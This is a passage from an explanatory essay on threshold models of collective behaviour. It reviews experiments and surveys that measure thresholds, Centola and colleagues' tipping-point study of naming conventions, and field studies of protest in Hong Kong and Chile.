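The spread of thresholds may help explain this jump. Regression predictions vary less than the quantities they predict, so equations that explain half of the variance give thresholds with only about 71 percent of the true standard deviation. In a crowd whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, nearly everybody joins. Equations that explain half of the variance would put the standard deviation at 10.6, below the critical value of 12.2, and the predicted riot would stop at about 1 percent of the crowd. Equations that explain 70 percent would put it at about 12.5, and the predicted riot would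 be complete. A researcher could avoid this error by adding the unexplained variation back at random.

Granovetter advised caution about Dozier's result. Some of the characteristics in the equations could not have been measured before the period the data cover, so their close correlation with thresholds may not explain anything. For example, if a woman approves of contraception partly because she already uses it, her approval cannot explain why she started. The umbrella problem also remains, since a health worker who persuaded women one by one would leave the same kind of record as women who copied one another.

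### Asking people what they would do

Another approach is to ask people in advance what they would do at different levels of participation. Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, did this with more than 5,000 Asian, Black, Hispanic and White adults in the United States. The topic was affirmative action. Each participant's threshold was the level of support among others at which they would switch sides.

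The preregistered study *Eliciting thresholds for collective behavior* (2023) used real donations to discourage careless answers. The researchers made a donation on each participant's behalf to a default organisation, which supported affirmative action for half of the participants and opposed it for the other half. Participants could override the default, and could make this choice depend on what other people did. They answered once with a representative sample of US residents as the other people, and once with a group more like themselves. Depending on the participant, this second group shared their gender, their race or a longer list of characteristics.

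The registered plan also varied how visible the choice was. For 80 percent of participants, overriding the default meant having their email address posted on a public website. The other 20 percent chose anonymously.

Janas and colleagues found that most men and women in all four racial groups made their support for affirmative action depend on how many others supported it, so the model passes Granovetter's test on this issue. Thresholds varied substantially and depended on how much people thought they would benefit and how much pressure they felt to conform, as the researchers had predicted.

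Thresholds also shifted after federal support for affirmative action changed, although people's perceived benefits and beliefs stayed the same. In the linear-quadratic game, a player's threshold depends on the cost of joining as well as the benefit, so it can change while the benefit stays the same, for instance if people come to see public support as riskier. The comparison is between two periods, so other events may have contributed to the shift. Either way, thresholds measured before a policy change may be out of date afterwards, which is consistent with Granovetter's view that thresholds are specific to a situation.

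*Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (Tănase, Algesheimer and Mariani, 2024) estimated thresholds from people's choices in experiments. The estimates helped predict the same people's choices in new tasks, in two settings with different degrees of social influence.

Both methods assume that each person has a single threshold. Someone who would join a medium-sized group but not a large one, like Granovetter's cautious rioter, cannot show this by naming one switching point. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption by asking for a separate decision at every level of participation, a technique called the *strategy method*.

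Their 399 participants decided whether to "adopt" a product, which was a draw from an urn of 40 balls. A blue ball paid 300 points and an orange ball paid nothing, while declining the draw paid a guaranteed 100 points. The urns differed in the share of visible balls that were blue (90 or 50 percent) and in the number of grey balls, whose colour was hidden. For each urn, participants said whether they would draw if none, one, two, three or all four members of a group had done so. The researchers later matched each participant with four others and paid the participant according to the answer they had given for the number of those four who actually adopted.

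In 92.9 percent of cases, the answers fitted a threshold: a participant who adopted at one level of adoption also adopted at all higher levels. This supports the threshold rule, but the method may have contributed to the result. Participants saw the numbers of adopters in increasing order, and Lazzaro and colleagues note that the strategy method may encourage consistent answers.

When 90 percent of the balls were blue and none were hidden, only 14 percent of participants made their choice depend on others, which is close to the case that Granovetter considered uninteresting. When half the balls in this urn were hidden, the share rose to 57.6 percent, and the average threshold among adopters rose from 0.30 to 1.59 people out of four. Making the product less attractive had a similar effect, with an average threshold of 1.83 when 50 percent of the balls were blue and none were hidden.

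That last figure is surprising because participants knew the odds exactly, so they could not learn anything about the urn from other people's choices. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been nearly indifferent and let others' choices decide, some may have been unsure how much they valued the gamble, or some may simply have conformed.

People also differed a good deal when facing the same urn. The urns' features and the participants' measured traits together explained 35 percent of the variance in adopters' thresholds. Adding a personal tendency for each participant, which can be estimated only from that person's own answers, raised this to 60 percent. A researcher who knew only the measured traits and the product would therefore explain much less than the 50 percent that Dozier's predictions needed, though thresholds for urns may be harder or easier to predict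 than thresholds for contraception.

Lazzaro and colleagues' experiment tests whether people follow thresholds, but it is not a threshold game, because the value of a draw does not depend on how many others adopt. Other people's choices matter because they may carry information, so the experiment cannot show whether people join because others' participation makes joining more rewarding.

The measured thresholds bear on the dispute about long links. Lazzaro and colleagues assigned them at random to simulated people on a ring, each with four neighbours, and let adoption spread from two adjacent people. Replacing some local links with random ones increased adoption of the more attractive urns, unless all the balls were hidden. Adoption of the less attractive urns hardly spread beyond the starting pair, with or without random links. Random links never reduced adoption, because every urn attracted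 some people who needed at most one other adopter. This agrees with Eckles and colleagues rather than with Centola and Macy, at least for private choices between gambles. Behaviour that requires social approval might attract far fewer people with such low thresholds.

### Tipping in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the payoffs and so can know people's thresholds without asking. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* to study how a committed minority can overturn an established convention.

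Centola and colleagues placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random, showed them a picture of a face, and asked each to give it a name without seeing the other's answer. They paid each partner 10 cents if the names matched and deducted 10 cents if they didn't match, though total winnings could not fall below zero. Participants saw only their own pair's answers. Every group soon settled on one name.

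Confederates of the researchers then began using a different name and never gave it up. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, the share of other members who adopted it was 72 to 100 percent. The largest minority that failed to establish the new name was 21 percent of its group.

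The payoffs alone do not explain why a quarter is enough. A participant does better with the new name only if more than half of the possible partners use it, so everybody has a threshold of one half. If participants had been able to see the whole group, a minority of a quarter would have persuaded nobody to switch.

But participants saw one partner at a time. In Centola and colleagues' model, each person remembers the last 12 names they encountered and uses the most common one. This rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of participants' choices. Suppose that people toss a coin in a tie, and write G(r) for the probability that someone chooses the new name when a share r of the group is using it. If a share C is committed, the group can settle only where

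r = C + (1 − C)G(r).

This is the condition F(r) = r for a crowd with some committed members. When a quarter of the group uses the new name, about 1.4 percent of the others will by chance have seen it in most of their last 12 encounters, and another 4 percent will have seen it in exactly half. When these people switch, the new name becomes more common, which leads others to switch.

| Committed share | Where use of the new name settles | Other members using it |
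|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 2% |
| 24% | 30% | 7% |
| 24.2% | 32% | 10% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

The curve just touches the diagonal at 24.2 percent, as it does at the critical spread in Granovetter's crowd with normally distributed thresholds. Centola and colleagues found the same value in simulations of large groups. Variation in people's experiences has the same role here as variation in thresholds has in Granovetter's model.

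Centola and colleagues say they do not expect the 25 percent figure to be universal, and this explanation shows why. In their simulations, people who remembered their last 100 encounters had a much more accurate picture of the group, and the minority had to reach about 40 percent to change the convention. When people valued a match on the new name twice as much as one on the old, less than 10 percent was enough. The experiment also used a name that nobody had reason to care about, whereas people may hold on to real conventions for emotional reasons.

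Conformity can also keep a harmful norm in place. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) starts from the theory that pressure to conform creates tipping points. Suppose that 20 people follow a norm. Someone who abandons it gains g but loses 1 for each of the others who still follow it, and someone who keeps to it loses 1 for each person who has abandoned it. If m others have abandoned the norm, the payoff is g − (19 − m) for abandoning it and −m for keeping to it. These are equal when m = (19 − g)/2, which is everyone's threshold.

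With g = 9, each person will abandon the norm only after five others have. If all 20 abandoned it together, each would gain 9, but if they respond only to what the others are doing now, nobody moves. If g rises slowly, the norm survives until g reaches 19, whereas people who could make an agreement would abandon the norm as soon as g was above zero. An experimenter who controls g can therefore test which equilibrium a group reaches, as well as whether its members have thresholds.

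### Protest in Hong Kong and Chile

Threshold models are best known for their application to riots and revolutions, but the most careful experiment on protest contradicts the models. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every 1 July, using 1,234 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

1. On 24 June 2016, the students reported whether they planned to march and guessed how many of their fellow participants planned to. The researchers paid for accurate guesses.
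2. On 30 June, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students that 17 percent of participants planned to march. All the students then guessed how many would actually go.
3. On 15 July, the students reported whether they had gone.

Before they heard the news, 873 students had underestimated the share of people who planned to march, by about nine percentage points on average, and 361 had overestimated it, by about 19. After hearing it, the students who had guessed too low became less likely to march themselves, and those who had guessed too high became more likely to. These effects would have been reversed if everybody had a threshold, or if participation were a strategic complement.

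A student who learned that many others planned to march might have concluded that the cause was good or that the researchers approved of marching. Either conclusion would have made the student more likely to go, so neither explains this result. The researchers relied on students' own reports of whether they had marched. They used an indirect survey technique to check whether students concealed sensitive political views, and found evidence that they answered truthfully.

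Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why students might prefer a smaller march:

- **Free-riding.** A large turnout benefits every supporter of democracy, including those who stay at home. Students who cared more about others were more likely to march, even when their ideology was the same.
- **Repression.** Students thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a crackdown.
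- **Signalling.** Going to a small march shows greater commitment. Students who marched after learning that fewer people would come had friends with more extreme views than other marchers did.

The second reason contradicts Granovetter's assumption that a rioter is safer in a larger riot, and agrees with Slee's doubts about safety in numbers. The first is harder to reconcile with the size of the march. In *Protest Puzzles*, Shadmehr (2019) sets the Hong Kong finding beside an older puzzle from the economist Gordon Tullock. One person has almost no effect on whether a revolution succeeds, so people who care only about the outcome should never take part. For the same reason, a student who cares only about the outcome has little to gain from marching, whatever the turnout. Free-riding explains the finding better if students feel a duty to take part, and feel it less strongly when others are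 already taking part.

Shadmehr notes that almost all current models of protest predict the opposite of what happened in Hong Kong. But the experiment changed students' expectations only within a limited range. Students initially expected around 155,000 people across the city to march, and fewer than 100,000 did. The march was an annual event that the authorities usually tolerated, so most students could be confident of not marching alone. Before the experiment began, they probably already expected enough marchers to feel safe. They may resemble Granovetter's restaurant diner, who has both a lower and an upper limit on the number of other diners, with only the upper limit affecting their decision.

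Cantoni and colleagues similarly expect people to avoid crowds mainly in long-running movements and in protests against partly democratic governments. They think participation by others may encourage people to join a single confrontation that will end in either the fall of a dictator or the defeat of the movement.

The economist Felipe González found that students in Chile were more likely to join protests when their peers did, which suggests that people do follow others. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the finding combines several effects, because a student whose friends are protesting may learn when and where to go, or become convinced that the cause is just, as well as learning how many people will be there. They raise the same objection to studies finding that the spread of an online social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa increased protest.

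Why people follow one another may not matter for predicting how a protest grows, but it matters more when participation falls. Someone who joined for safety in numbers has a reason to leave when others do, while someone who joined after learning about a grievance still knows about it. A protest that relies on safety in numbers can therefore unravel like the line of reading lamps, but one that grew as people learned about a grievance need not.

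The two results are also compatible if the students in Hong Kong and Chile were responding to different people. Suppose a student gains 1 for each friend who marches, loses 0.1 for each percent of the university that marches, and marches if the total is above zero. With two friends and 17 percent of the university marching, the total is 2 − 1.7 = 0.3, and the student marches. If 25 percent of the university marches, the total falls to −0.5 and the student stays at home, but a third friend would raise it to 0.5. A study of friends would find that this student follows others, and an experiment on expected turnout would find the opposite. Neither study alone could give the student's threshold, because the model would need separate terms for friends and strangers, with opposite signs.

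### From measured thresholds to outcomes

The most direct test of Granovetter's model would be to measure the thresholds of a whole group in advance, let the group act, and compare the result with the outcome the recursion predicts. Dozier came close, but he inferred thresholds from what people had already done. Tănase and colleagues describe the comparison with real diffusion as a task for future research.

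Such a test would need very accurate measurements. Suppose a crowd's thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 11, so that about 2 percent of people join. If people's survey answers are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 6, the measured standard deviation will be √(11² + 6²), or about 12.5. That is above the critical value, so a researcher who put the answers into the recursion would predict that everybody joins. Regression, by contrast, makes thresholds look more alike than they are. A crowd far from the critical value would be easier to predict but a weaker test, because simpler methods might predict it equally well.

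The researcher would also need to know whom each person watches. Participants in the survey by Janas and colleagues responded to a representative sample of Americans, whereas people deciding whether to speak up usually see friends and coworkers. Lazzaro and colleagues randomly assigned the thresholds they measured to positions in networks, and warn that real diffusion may differ if people with low thresholds cluster together or have unusually many links.

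Granovetter's most famous claim, that replacing one person can greatly change what a group does, is the hardest to test. In one of Centola and colleagues' comparisons, the successful minority had only one more member than the unsuccessful one. But the two groups contained different people, who met in a different random order, so chance might also explain the different outcomes. To isolate the effect of one person, an experimenter would have to run many groups of each kind and compare how often the convention changed.
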